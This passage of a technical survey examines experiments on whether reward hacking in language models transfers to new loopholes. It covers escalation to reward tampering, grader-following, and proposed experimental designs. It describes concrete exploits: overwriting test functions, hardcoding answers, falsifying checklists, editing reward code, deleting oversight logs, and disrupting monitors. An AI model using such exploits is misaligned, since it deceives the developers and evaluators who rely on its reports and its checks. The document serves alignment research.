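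When the panel rated overall quality on a seven-point scale without the rubric, ratings in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points. Comparing only the two medical arms would show the 1.31 points of additional damage with the weak judge but miss the 0.95 points that both arms lost. The researchers could see this shared loss only because they also measured the untrained model and asked the panel to judge without the rubric.

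## Testing whether exploits carry over to new loopholes

Most of the experiments described so far tested models on the same loophole they had trained with, such as replacing a test function or pleasing a weak judge. These experiments could not show whether the models had also become more likely to exploit other graders. To test this, researchers divide the loopholes into two groups before training, train models on one group and measure hacking on the other.

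### How the test works

The training and held-out loopholes should differ in technique as well as in task. If ending the program early fools the graders of both a coding task and a data-cleaning task, training on one and testing on the other would show only whether the model can apply the same trick to a new task. Experimenters can check for this overlap by submitting the training exploits to the held-out graders by hand. If an exploit earns a reward from one of these graders, that grader's loophole isn't really held out.

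The hackable arm trains with the first group of loopholes open, and the robust arm trains on the same tasks with those loopholes closed. Neither arm trains on the held-out tasks. Models from both arms then attempt the held-out tasks with the loopholes open, and

transfer = *H*<sub>new</sub> − *R*<sub>new</sub>

where *H*<sub>new</sub> and *R*<sub>new</sub> are the two arms' hack rates on the held-out loopholes.

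Experimenters can also ask the models outright to look for loopholes, to learn how many they are able to find. As in any comparison of the arms, experimenters should measure accuracy with the loopholes closed too.

The meaning of a positive result depends on how different the held-out loophole is from the ones in training. For a model that has learned to replace the function run_tests(), the degrees of difference might be as follows.

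| Distance | Example of a held-out loophole | What a hack requires |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed function | The test function is now called verify_answer() | Reading the new name |
| New task, same exploit | A data-cleaning job also uses a test function that the model can replace | Recognising the same flaw elsewhere |
| New exploit | The test function is protected, but the answer key is in a readable file | A different technique |
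| New domain | An AI judge scores medical advice and favours a confident tone | A different technique against a different kind of grader |
| More serious exploit | The model can edit the file that computes its own reward | An act that is more harmful or more clearly forbidden |

A more serious exploit isn't always more technically different from what a model has already learned. Editing a reward file is a grave act, but a model that has learned to edit test files may need no new technique to do it. It is best to record seriousness and technical difference separately.

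At the short end of the scale, *Steering RL Training*, which included a robust arm, already provides good evidence of carryover, because the models from its hackable arm kept hacking when the problems and function names changed. None of the experiments below included a robust arm trained with reinforcement learning, so their results depend heavily on the controls they used instead.

### The first study, on GPT-3.5 Turbo

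In May 2024, Kei Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues published what they described as the first study of whether reward hacking generalises. They built eight sets of multiple-choice tasks, four for training and four for testing. Two of the training sets rewarded the model for agreeing with a user, either about an opinion or about a fact. The other two were called "theory of mind mirroring" and "revealing score". The test sets offered more consequential hacks:

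- In two sets of scenarios, the model could gain approval or reward by taking actions that affected the world.
- In code selection, it could choose code that passed the tests over code that was correct.
- In the email assistant set, it could gain reward by ignoring emails.

The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo by expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the model learns from its own highest-reward answers. In each round, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, a grader picked the one with the highest reward, and the researchers finetuned the model on the selected answers. They ran 15 rounds, each with 100 prompts from each training set. Unlike GRPO, expert iteration doesn't train the model away from low-scoring answers.

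The model reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering, and the scratchpad did not count towards the reward. After training, hacking on the four test sets was on average 2.6 times as common as before. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point for the email assistant to 19 points for code selection. In samples labelled by GPT-4 Turbo, the trained model's reasoning more often covered what the user believed and how the answer would be evaluated. This may explain why hacking carried over, since such reasoning helps with many graders. But the only control was the same model before expert iteration.

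A separate set of experiments used supervised finetuning, in which the model imitated answers written by GPT-4. One version of the model was trained on examples of hacking, another on helpful and honest answers, and a third had no extra training. In most settings, the honest examples also made hacking more common. The researchers suggest that finetuning on almost any data can weaken a model's safeguards, and that the examples also taught the model how to handle this type of question. They therefore compared the hacking examples with whichever control had the higher hacking rate. The hacking examples raised hacking on held-out sets by a factor of 1.3 to 2 across finetuning and a variant that placed the examples in the prompt.

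Transfer failed in several places. Finetuning on hacks did not raise hacking on code selection when the model used scratchpad reasoning, or on "revealing score" when it did not. Another test used only the opinion questions and compared a model finetuned on its own flattering answers with one finetuned on an unfiltered sample of answers. This is close to a matched control, because the prompts were the same and only the selection of answers differed. Hacking rose on every other set except code selection and the email assistant, which the researchers considered the least similar to flattery.

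Code selection showed the largest rise after expert iteration but no rise in two of the finetuning tests. Predicting transfer therefore requires considering the training method as well as how different a held-out task seems from the training tasks. The tasks were also very easy to hack, because the model only had to pick an option, and it sometimes picked the hack without appearing to aim for it. The study measured whether training made the model favour such options, but barely tested whether the model could find a loophole itself.

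### From number puzzles to ordinary programming

Countdown-Code offers a harder test, because the model has to write the exploit. Khalifa and colleagues gave ordinary programming problems from HumanEval and LeetCode to three models that had learned to hack number puzzles. All three had imitated the contaminated demonstrations before reinforcement learning.

The model could see up to three tests for each problem, and the rest were hidden. An AI monitor, GPT-5-nano, flagged a solution as a hack if it copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers that could not work in general. An honest attempt with a bug did not count as a hack, even if it passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. The monitor's agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81), so differences of a few points mean little.

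On HumanEval, the hacking share rose from 4% in the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41% after both imitation and reinforcement learning, and from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The effects of the two stages are easier to separate in Qwen3-8B, whose share was still only 3% after imitation and reached 17% after reinforcement learning. On the harder LeetCode problems, the three models' final shares were 10% to 14%.

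Khalifa and colleagues calculated these percentages only over solutions that passed the visible tests, unlike usual hack rates, to avoid treating a model that fails everything as one that never cheats. But this means the percentage can rise without any additional hacking. Suppose a model writes 72 honest solutions that pass and 3 hacks, so hacks make up 4%. If training damages its programming so badly that only 5 honest solutions pass, the same 3 hacks make up 38%. A fall that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the rise. Also reporting hacks as a share of all rollouts would show whether it did.

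The study has no robust arm, only runs in which a detected hack earned a reduced reward. These runs used the same demonstrations and puzzles, so comparing them shows how the size of the reward for hacking affected transfer. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, larger penalties lowered the share from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. This is the study's best evidence that rewarding the exploit caused much of the transfer. The 15% on HumanEval is still well above the original 3%, and it could come from the demonstrations, reinforcement learning in general or the partial reward that a hack still earned.

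Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models generalised a disposition to exploit rather than a particular technique. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had overwritten the checking function on the puzzles, while the HumanEval hacks were hardcoded answers. But the two techniques are more alike than they sound. The puzzle exploit replaces the body of a function with a line that returns a constant. In one published HumanEval example, the same model was asked for a function that finds a number's largest divisor and wrote one that always returns 1, with a comment about overriding the implementation so that the test passes. This could well be the exploit from training applied to a different file. A published example from Qwen3-8B is less similar to that exploit, since it lists the visible inputs one by one and gives the expected output for each.

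The HumanEval setting was also familiar to the models, because the prompt presented each problem as two editable files and asked for both back in the same format as the puzzles. Some of the hacking may therefore be a habit tied to that format. Giving the trained models the same problems as plain text would show how much of the hacking depends on the format.

Khursheed and colleagues tested their exploit-trained model on tasks that differed from its training tasks to varying degrees, again using the model before reinforcement learning as the control. The hack rate of gpt-oss-20b rose sharply on short coding problems with contradictory tests. It rose only slightly on larger software tasks with the same kind of contradiction and on School of Reward Hacks, whose tasks include writing a thank-you note that earns points for words such as "grateful".

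Because gpt-oss-20b already hacked often on School of Reward Hacks, its rate had less room to rise, so this result may not show that transfer fades as tasks become less like the training tasks. Better evidence comes from models that the researchers had first trained to follow a written set of principles, including a rule against gaming evaluations. That training lowered hacking on School of Reward Hacks. After reinforcement learning in the hackable environments, these models also learned to hack coding tasks, but they still hacked less on the text tasks in School of Reward Hacks than gpt-oss-20b did after the same reinforcement learning. Yudelson and Ivanov, whose environments Khursheed and colleagues used, also found transfer in their own experiment.

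### Thirteen exploits that the models had not seen

After its difficulties with reinforcement learning, EleutherAI turned to supervised finetuning. It finetuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of its 26 kinds of exploit, for ten passes through the data, and tested them on the other 13. The control was each model before finetuning. This directly tests transfer to new exploits, but the models had imitated hacks instead of finding them through reward.

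The tests came in two versions, one that explicitly asked the model to look for exploits and one that did not.

| Model after finetuning | Held-out exploits found when asked | Held-out exploits used when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | about 35% | about 25% |
| Qwen3 32B | about 35% | under 5% |

After finetuning, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 were equally able to find new exploits when asked, but GPT-OSS was more inclined to use them unasked. It used about seven-tenths as many exploits unasked as when asked, while Qwen3 used less than one-seventh as many. A test that only asked for exploits would have missed this difference. Finetuning raised both families' exploit rates when they were asked. When they weren't asked, it significantly raised only GPT-OSS's rate.

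Finetuning mostly made the models more reliable at held-out exploits they could already find on request, so the finetuning examples may have acted largely as a signal that exploits were welcome. There were a few exceptions, such as an exploit EleutherAI calls "mock functionality replacement", which appeared in the larger Qwen3 model and in GPT-OSS 20B only after finetuning.

The smallest model, Qwen3 4B, had a high success rate on the exploit that relies on incomplete tests, but mainly because the count included honest attempts that failed on unusual inputs the tests didn't cover. EleutherAI left the model out of further comparisons.

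A matched control would take little compute: finetune the same models on honest solutions to the same problems, for the same ten passes. Without it, some of the rise in GPT-OSS could come from finetuning itself, as it did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The gap between the two families is a separate matter, because both had the same finetuning on the same examples. It shows that a result from one family can't be generalized to all models.

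### Between code and flattery

Coding exploits and flattery share few techniques, so a model that flatters more after learning to cheat at code would be good evidence of a broad effect. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, report this result and its reverse. They trained models to exploit one weakness at a time and measured the others. They measured sycophancy by whether a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed, and code gaming by whether GPT-4 judged that a model had hardcoded test answers or tampered with the checks.

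| Weakness exploited in training | Sycophancy rate | Code-gaming rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised finetuning only) | 36.2% | 4.2% |
| Code gaming | 58.7% | – |
| Sycophancy | – | 28.3% |
| Preference for long answers | 41.8% | 22.6% |

Beigi and colleagues trained each of these models as an opponent for a reward-hacking detector they wanted to build, so the models did not simply encounter a faulty grader during ordinary training. The reward combined the score from a fixed reward model with a penalty for responses the detector flagged as exploitative. The detector kept learning from the model's outputs, so the model had to keep finding exploits that looked like genuine responses. Training used PPO with a KL penalty.

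The spread to other domains might therefore come from learning to exploit the reward model, learning to evade the detector, or PPO itself. The reference model in the table had only supervised finetuning, so comparing against it can't rule out any of these causes.

The last row gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Writing longer answers has no obvious connection with hardcoding test results, yet training on length raised code gaming by 18.4 points. Training on sycophancy raised it by 24.1 points, so only about 6 points are specific to sycophancy. Training on any exploit may strengthen the same general tendency. Or this kind of training may make the model worse at programming, or disturb it in some other way, so that it falls back on hardcoding regardless of which exploit it was trained on. The table doesn't show which explanation is right or how much the rates vary between runs.

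The evidence in the other direction is somewhat better. Code gaming raised sycophancy by 22.5 points, while length gaming raised it by only 5.6, even though both models were trained with PPO against a detector. Something about the code training therefore had an effect beyond that of the shared procedure. To show that the loophole was responsible, researchers would need to train another model on the same coding tasks with hidden tests, so that hardcoding earned no reward. Training both versions without the detector would also remove the effect of rewarding models for evading it.

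### From mild exploits to serious ones

A model may use a serious exploit so rarely that reinforcement learning never rewards it. Learning milder exploits first could make the serious one more common. If learning to flatter makes a model somewhat more likely to falsify a record, and learning to falsify records makes it somewhat more likely to tamper with its own reward, training could reach an exploit that it would never have found directly. Researchers test this with an escalation curriculum, a series of hackable tasks ordered from the mildest exploit to the most serious. Each stage starts with the model trained in the previous one, and the final stage is only for testing.

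Denison and colleagues (2024) introduced a curriculum of this kind, running from sycophancy to reward tampering. They found that models trained on the earlier tasks could go on to tamper with their own reward, according to McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, who rebuilt the curriculum for GPT-4o-mini. The rebuilt version has five tasks:

1. The model answers a philosophical question and earns reward for agreeing with the user.
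2. It rates a user's bad poems and earns reward for a generous score.
3. It reports whether a checklist is complete, and earns reward for saying so although some items are unfinished. A note in the file warns that the user will check.
4. It does the same with a differently presented checklist.
5. It looks for a number that isn't in any of the files, and can reach the code that computes its reward. To tamper successfully, it must change that code and also disable a test that guards it.

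McKee-Reid and colleagues trained the model on the first four tasks, with one round of expert iteration per task. They compared two ways of collecting the training examples. In the standard method, the model had one attempt at each task. In the other, it saw its reward after a failed attempt, reflected on how to improve, and tried again, with up to five attempts in total. Both methods had the same limit on generated text, and each had three runs.

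No run with the standard method tampered with its reward, while two of the three runs with reflection did so in very rare cases. This contrast is weaker than it looks because only one of the standard runs was complete. The other two stopped after the second task because they had produced fewer than ten successful examples of the third, and McKee-Reid and colleagues did not test them on the later tasks. One of the reflection runs also stopped early, with five successful examples.

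Reflection had large effects even without finetuning. GPT-4o-mini never falsified the fourth task's checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of the sequences in which it could reflect and retry. Among the more capable models tested, the rate was as high as 97%. So a model can go from honest reports to false ones within a single conversation, without training on milder exploits. Only reward tampering did not appear this way. Some of the falsified checklists seem to have been misunderstandings, because the model sometimes tried to finish the missing items and was not clearly trying to deceive.

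Neither method had an arm with robust graders in the early stages. Both sets of runs learned mild exploits, so comparing them shows the effect of reflection but not of the mild exploits. A full test of escalation needs several arms, all measured on the same final task.

| Arm | Training before the final test | What comparing it with the full curriculum shows |
|---|---|---|
| Full curriculum | All early stages hackable | – |
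| Robust early stages | Same tasks, order and amount of training, with the loopholes closed | Whether learning the earlier exploits matters |
| First stage only | The mildest exploit, for the same total amount of training | Whether the intermediate steps matter |
| Last training stage only | The most serious training exploit, for the same total amount of training | Whether the gradual start matters |
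| Untrained model | None | How much all of the training changed, for any reason |

The arm with robust early stages is essential. In the rebuilt curriculum, a robust grader would ignore the user's views on philosophy, reward an accurate rating of the poems and reward an admission that the checklist is incomplete. This would train the model to be honest in situations much like the final test, as well as removing a temptation. The arm's rate on that test could therefore fall below the untrained model's, and the gap between the arms would then combine one arm learning to deceive with the other learning not to. Including the untrained model's rate would show whether this had happened.

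Runs that find too few successful hacks to continue should still take the final test and count in their assigned arm.

### Finetuning on minor harm and testing on serious harm

Supervised finetuning lets researchers test escalation in one step, without waiting for the model to find each exploit. A later experiment did this with GPT-4.1 and 8,993 AI-written tasks. Each task explained how the grader would compute the reward, listed the available commands and made clear that the possible hack was unethical and forbidden.

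In one example, the model controls a drone that searches a burnt warehouse and earns a point for every hot spot in its thermal images. The model can raise its score by using an onboard torch to set fire to pallets soaked in ethanol. A program checks the flight log for use of the torch, but the model can delete the log entries that show it before the check.

The researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 tasks in which the hack did only minor harm, such as sending an unwanted notification, and tested it on tasks where the hack did serious harm. Half of the training tasks included oversight that a successful hack had to avoid. On serious tasks with oversight, the rate of successful hacking rose from 28% to 78%. When none of the training tasks had oversight, so that the model was never trained to avoid detection, the rate rose from 23% to 50%. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, the rate rose less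 in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

Human checkers confirmed the difference in seriousness, though it was smaller than intended. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the tasks meant to be very minor at 2.2 on average and those meant to be very serious at 4.1. They also found that 22 of 25 hackable tasks worked as designed. Faults in the remaining tasks could not produce a rise of 50 points. The two starting rates, 28% and 23%, come from the same unmodified model on the same kind of task, so two tests can evidently differ by about five points without any training.

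These effects are much larger than the rare tampering in the curriculum experiments, but the model had less to work out. The finetuning examples demonstrated the highest-reward response, and the prompts stated the reward and the forbidden actions in the same format in training and testing. The model may have learned a simple rule for such prompts, to choose the commands that maximise the stated reward and ignore the prohibitions. That rule would produce serious hacks as readily as minor ones. Learning it would still be worrying, but it might not apply when the prompt doesn't state the reward.

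The control was GPT-4.1 before finetuning. A much closer control is also possible, because the collection includes versions of the tasks in which honest work earns more reward than hacking. Researchers could train another copy of the model to imitate the best honest responses on the same number of minor-harm tasks, then give it the serious-harm test. This copy might not stay near 28%, since honest examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo hack more.

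## Telling a general tendency from a set of tricks

Suppose a well-controlled experiment finds that models from the hackable arm exploit a held-out loophole more often than models from the robust arm. Training with the hackable grader caused the difference, but the result doesn't show what those models learned. They may have recognised a trick from training in a new setting, become better at finding flaws in graders, or become more willing to exploit flaws they could already find. Developers can deal with a model that only reuses learned tricks by closing every known loophole, but a model that looks for new loopholes would remain a problem.

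### What each explanation predicts

Apart from accidents, a model that hacks has to look for a flaw, find an exploit that works, and use it. For any one loophole,

hack rate = *l* × *f* × *u*

where *l* is the share of rollouts in which the model looks for a flaw, *f* is the share of those in which it finds a working exploit, and *u* is the share of those in which it uses the exploit. A stock of tricks raises *f* only where one of the tricks works, while better flaw-finding raises *f* on unfamiliar loopholes too. Greater willingness raises *l*, *u* or both. A general tendency to exploit requires both, because it means looking for loopholes as well as using them.

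Researchers can vary the test to tell these changes apart. If they ask the model to look for an exploit and use it, *l* and *u* should be high in both arms, so any remaining gap mostly reflects *f*. EleutherAI's two model families, for example, did equally well when asked but differed widely when not asked. Researchers can also choose loopholes that no exploit from training works on, or make the model's first attempt fail and see what it does next.

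| What training changed | Hackable arm when asked to look | Hackable arm when it must invent an exploit, unasked | Hackable arm after a failed first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of tricks | More hacks, but only where a trained trick works | No more hacks than the robust arm | Tries other trained tricks, then stops hacking |
| Skill at finding flaws | More hacks, including new exploits | Slightly more hacks, if the model rarely looks for flaws or uses them | Finds better alternatives if asked to continue, but is no more likely to continue unasked |
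| Willingness | About as many hacks as the robust arm | More hacks, where the model is able to find an exploit | Looks for another exploit |

Training can change more than one of these at once, and uneven results are easy to misread. Suppose training raises *l* × *u* from 5% to 50% on every loophole. If *f* is 90% for an obvious flaw and 10% for a well-hidden one, the hack rate rises from 4.5% to 45% on the obvious flaw but only from 0.5% to 5% on the hidden one. This looks like strong transfer to the first flaw and almost none to the second, even though willingness rose equally for both.

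### Training on many kinds of loophole

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, on varied hackable coding environments to make it hard for the models to succeed by memorising a few exploits. The tasks included fixing bugs in real Python projects, rewriting part of a library without using the original, and solving competition problems. The researchers did not implant knowledge of the hacks with synthetic documents, but they used a curriculum to encourage exploration and changed the mix of environments as the models mastered some of them.

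In one family of tasks, the tests worked in different ways, so that no single exploit would defeat them all. All they had in common was that each was a command that had to finish with the exit code for success. gpt-oss-120b learned to replace bash, the program that runs such commands, with a dummy that always reported success, but more often it overwrote the tests or read the expected outputs and returned them. Kimi K2.5 usually wrote the expected outputs into its code. gpt-oss-120b often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat, which Kimi K2.5 never did.

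In held-out environments, the trained models attempted hacks much more often than their untrained versions, and succeeded more often. The tests included ImpossibleBench, School of Reward Hacks and a chess game against the Stockfish engine in which a model can cheat. In another environment, the task was to speed up parallel computations, and the researchers expected models to cheat by acquiring more processors than the rules allowed. Hacking rose steadily over training, but the models mostly did long calculations before the timer started and reused the results, which the researchers hadn't expected.

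Here the model may have applied a familiar trick in a new place rather than invented a new exploit, since Yudelson and Ivanov's list of hacks in the training environments includes computing answers before a timer starts.

Transfer was also uneven. The researchers expected the models to hack every time in the log_hacks environment, which resembled some of the training, but the exploit seemed to be too difficult for them. In a maze environment, a model could search the file system for the file that computed its reward. It rarely did, but when it did, it exploited the file successfully. In a number-guessing environment, both models took the most highly rewarded action when they came across it, but they rarely explored enough to find it. Transcripts from the held-out environments often showed a model trying the first exploit it thought of and then stopping, whereas on the training environments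 the models would work through one strategy after another.

Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a wide range of hacking strategies and a weak drive to use them instead of making honest attempts. They argue that a general drive for reward would have produced fairly even gains wherever a model could game the reward. But the large gains came in environments that were close to the training tasks or had obvious scoring.

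Uneven gains are weak evidence for this conclusion, because differences in how hard the flaws are to find would produce them even if willingness to exploit flaws had risen equally everywhere. The maze and number-guessing results are more informative because they separate looking for an exploit from using one. The models used the exploits they found but seldom looked for any, so *u* was high and *l* was low. This fits a set of tricks better than a general tendency, but it doesn't show that training raised *u*, because the untrained models might also have used an exploit once they had found it.

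The researchers give several other reasons for caution. Nearly all the training tasks were software tasks, and the models hacked much more often on software than on other tasks. Training may have been too short or poorly tuned, particularly for Kimi K2.5, which never learned to hack the bug-fixing environment. The researchers also applied a slight length penalty, which may have discouraged exploration. A run with a robust grader and the same penalty would have shown whether the models stopped early because of the penalty or because of what they learned from hacking. The study compares the trained models only with untrained ones, so reinforcement learning on code might also account for part of the rise in hacking.

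Yudelson and Ivanov also tested for emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow bad behaviour, and found essentially none. They asked the models open-ended questions about their views and goals, and ran six tests of conduct that covered sabotage, cooperation with malicious people and disruption of a monitoring system. Scores were close to zero before and after training, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes disrupted the monitor both times.

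They then tried to provoke misalignment by telling an already trained model, in the strongest terms, never to hack, while continuing to reward it for hacking. This is the reverse of an inoculation prompt, which presents hacking as acceptable. The hack rate dropped briefly and then recovered. After about 50 steps, the results of the tests for wider misbehaviour had hardly changed.

The lack of a control run with a robust grader matters less for this null result than for the rise in hacking. A misalignment rate can't fall below zero, so models that score about zero can't be much more misaligned than any control. Both models did develop emergent misalignment when the researchers used supervised finetuning instead, so they aren't immune to it.

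### Hacking in code and in text

Khursheed and colleagues trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on a subset of the same environments for 50 steps, with 40 tasks per step and eight attempts per task. Their three tests require different amounts of skill, which helps separate the ability to find an exploit from the willingness to use it.

The rise from 3% to 38% came on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, the set of short coding problems in ImpossibleBench. The prompt told the model to stop and report any faulty tests, so hacking meant ignoring an instruction. Hacking rose only slightly on Impossible-SWEbench, which uses larger software projects, and on School of Reward Hacks.

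Khursheed and colleagues also gave models the original versions of the coding tasks, with tests that honest solutions could pass. Reward-hacking training improved performance on the short problems, so the extra hacking on those problems doesn't seem to come from losing the ability to solve them honestly. The training lowered performance on the larger projects, where weaker programming may have kept the hack rate down, because an attempt counted as a hack only if it passed the contradictory tests.

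School of Reward Hacks comes closer to measuring willingness alone, because the prompt states the scoring rule and finding the exploit takes almost no skill. The character-trained models, which had first learned to follow a written constitution, still hacked about half as often on this test as gpt-oss-20b after the same reinforcement learning. Yet they had learned to hack coding tasks, even without the tools they used in training. If reinforcement learning had taught a uniform willingness to exploit, it should have removed more of this difference.

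Another comparison gives stronger evidence that willingness depends on the setting. During the reward-hacking training, Khursheed and colleagues added either ordinary chat requests or the same number of questions that tested whether the model followed its constitution. Each character-trained model had three runs with each addition. Both models later hacked on 37% of School of Reward Hacks tasks after training with the chat requests, compared with 26% and 24% after training with the constitution questions. The constitution questions did not reduce hacking on ImpossibleBench. Rewarding good conduct in single-turn conversations evidently made the models less willing to hack in that setting, but not in coding tasks.

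The two character-trained models also had a control that gpt-oss-20b lacked. The researchers trained one copy of each for 50 steps on bug-fixing tasks from the SWE-smith collection, and restored the original tests before grading so that editing them earned no reward. The two models differed in whether their constitution simply assigned them the rules or derived the rules from American interests.

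| Hack rate on Impossible-LiveCodeBench | Constitution assigns the rules | Constitution derives the rules from American interests |
|---|---|---|
| After SWE-smith training | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| After reward-hacking training | 52% | 13% |

For the first model, ordinary reinforcement learning on code can't plausibly explain the hacking. For the second, the control's hacking rate was about half that of the hackable runs, and with only one control run, the remaining 6.6-point gap could be chance. The SWE-smith tasks also differ from the hackable ones, so a gap may partly reflect the tasks. Khursheed and colleagues excluded one hackable run of the first model because its reasoning output had broken down. This is understandable, but it means the comparison doesn't include every run in its assigned arm.

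On School of Reward Hacks, the SWE-smith training raised the first model's hack rate from 23% to 30%. The hack rate on this test can therefore rise several points without a deliberately hackable grader, so gpt-oss-20b's slight rise is weak evidence about what it learned from the loopholes.

### Reasoning aimed at the grader

The best evidence for a broader tendency comes from models that reason about how they will be scored. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. For example, a model fixing a bug is metagaming if it speculates about hidden tests that might run after it submits its work. They studied part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training.

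During this training, o3 increasingly recognised when its alignment was being tested. It said so in 2% of samples from such tests at the start and 20.6% at the end, although it had not trained on tests of this kind. Broader metagaming also rose, on both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. The model considered more possibilities about what might earn reward, and more often searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, because in a scenario where the model could falsify logs, metagaming increased steadily while its reasoning stayed about the same length.

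Yudelson and Ivanov's models usually did not search for the grader. A model that searches for it in unfamiliar settings is doing more than repeating a memorised trick. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a related change in a simple test, where capabilities-focused training strengthened a model's preference for hints about reward over direct instructions.

But a model can reason about its grader without exploiting it. According to OpenAI, successful reward hacking remained very rare across o3's training environments throughout this period. In a test where the model could falsify its answers to a safety review board, it reasoned more and more about oversight and reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. The researchers also leave open whether such a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

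Written reasoning may not reveal what drives a model's choices, so researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed models' beliefs about the grader and measured the effect on behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, summarise the method. They finetune two copies of a model on synthetic documents. For one copy, the documents claim that the grader prefers a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer explicit loops. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then measure

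grader gap = rate of compact code when the grader prefers it − rate when users prefer it

The gap is large and positive for a model that follows the grader, and negative for one that follows its users. Other pairs of copies set the grader against OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies this test to versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with hackable unit tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. Yudelson and Ivanov used the same starting models and type of training, but the paper does not say that these are their models.

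| Average grader gap on short Python tasks | Unmodified model | Reward-hacking model |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Knowing how to edit a test file doesn't explain why a model would change how it builds lists, and the documents never mentioned the exploits from training. The researchers therefore argue that the models learned a broad tendency to satisfy the grader. This is a good argument against the view that they learned only tricks, but it doesn't show that the loopholes caused this tendency, because the researchers compared the models with unmodified ones.

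The paper's results for o3 make this a serious gap. Across four checkpoints from the run that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied for metagaming, the grader gap tended to grow, while gaps between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little. The researchers also tested whether a model would break a promise to a supervisor to finish a coding task. An early checkpoint broke it 40% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 24% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The run had very little successful hacking, so a model trained with robust graders might also learn to follow the grader. Loopholes would then explain which exploits a model knows, but they wouldn't explain why its behavior depends on what the grader rewards.

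A large grader gap is also different from a tendency to hack. The documents tell the model what the grader prefers, so the model doesn't have to discover it, and choosing a coding style breaks no rule. Højmark and colleagues point out that neither trait implies the other. A model can skip difficult tests out of habit without reasoning about the grader, and a model that follows its grader can behave well as long as the grader rewards good work.

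This makes the toolkit reading and the broader reading easier to reconcile. After reward-hacking training, gpt-oss-120b may follow the grader's preferences closely when it knows them, but make little effort to discover them in a new environment. Yudelson and Ivanov's results mainly concern the effort to discover these preferences, while the grader gap measures how the model behaves once it knows them.

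### An experiment that would separate them

gpt-oss-120b would be a good starting model, since it learned to hack without hints or synthetic documents. The hackable arm would train on varied environments like Yudelson and Ivanov's, and the robust arm on the same tasks with the loopholes closed and the same length penalty, if any. Five runs per arm would be a reasonable minimum. The untrained model should take all the tests too, to show how much reinforcement learning changed in both arms.

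After training, the researchers would try every exploit from the rollouts on the held-out graders, to separate familiar loopholes from those that require a new exploit. They would then know whether the model had invented a result like the precomputed answers in the processor task. Some of the new loopholes should lie outside software, for example in writing tasks with an AI judge.

Each held-out task would come in four versions.

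| Version | What the model encounters | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | A request to find and report flaws in the grader | Skill at finding exploits, *f* |
| Disclosed | A file that describes a working exploit, with no suggestion to use it | Willingness to use a known exploit, *u* |
| Plain | No mention of the loophole | The ordinary hack rate, *l* × *f* × *u* |
| Blocked | As in the plain version, but the first exploit the model tries fails and another would work | Persistence |

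Dividing the plain hack rate by *f* × *u* gives an estimate of *l*, the share of rollouts in which the model looks for a flaw unasked. Suppose that on a new loophole *f* is 40% in both arms, while *u* is 20% in the robust arm and 60% in the hackable arm. If the plain hack rates are 2% and 12%, then *l* is 25% in the robust arm and 50% in the hackable arm. In this example, training with the hackable grader has made the models more likely to look for flaws and to exploit them, but no better at finding them. If the same pattern held across many new loopholes, including some outside software, it would be strong evidence of a general tendency.

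With plain hack rates of 2% and 6% instead, *l* would be 25% in both arms. The models would be more likely to use an exploit they happened to find, but no more likely to look for one. If the arms differed only in *f*, and only on familiar loopholes, the models would have learned a set of tricks.

The estimates depend on the audit and disclosed versions working as intended. A model might search less thoroughly in an audit than when reward is at stake, or treat a disclosed exploit as an invitation or a test. Varying the wording of both versions would show how sensitive the results are to these reactions. Researchers should calculate *l* separately for each loophole before averaging, and treat it as very uncertain where *f* × *u* is small. They should also measure how long models from both arms persist on difficult tasks without loopholes, since training can change persistence in general.

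Finally, researchers could measure the grader gap in both arms. If the gap grew equally in both, the models' sensitivity to the grader would come from reinforcement learning in general. A larger gap in the hackable arm would show that learning to exploit loopholes had added to that sensitivity.

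## Checking for wider misbehaviour against the robust arm

A model tested on a held-out loophole can still gain reward by cheating. Researchers also want to know whether learning to hack changes how a model behaves when there is no reward to gain, such as when a user asks what it would do with unlimited power, or when it has the chance to frame a colleague. If it does, closing loopholes after training won't stop this misbehaviour, because it doesn't depend on them.

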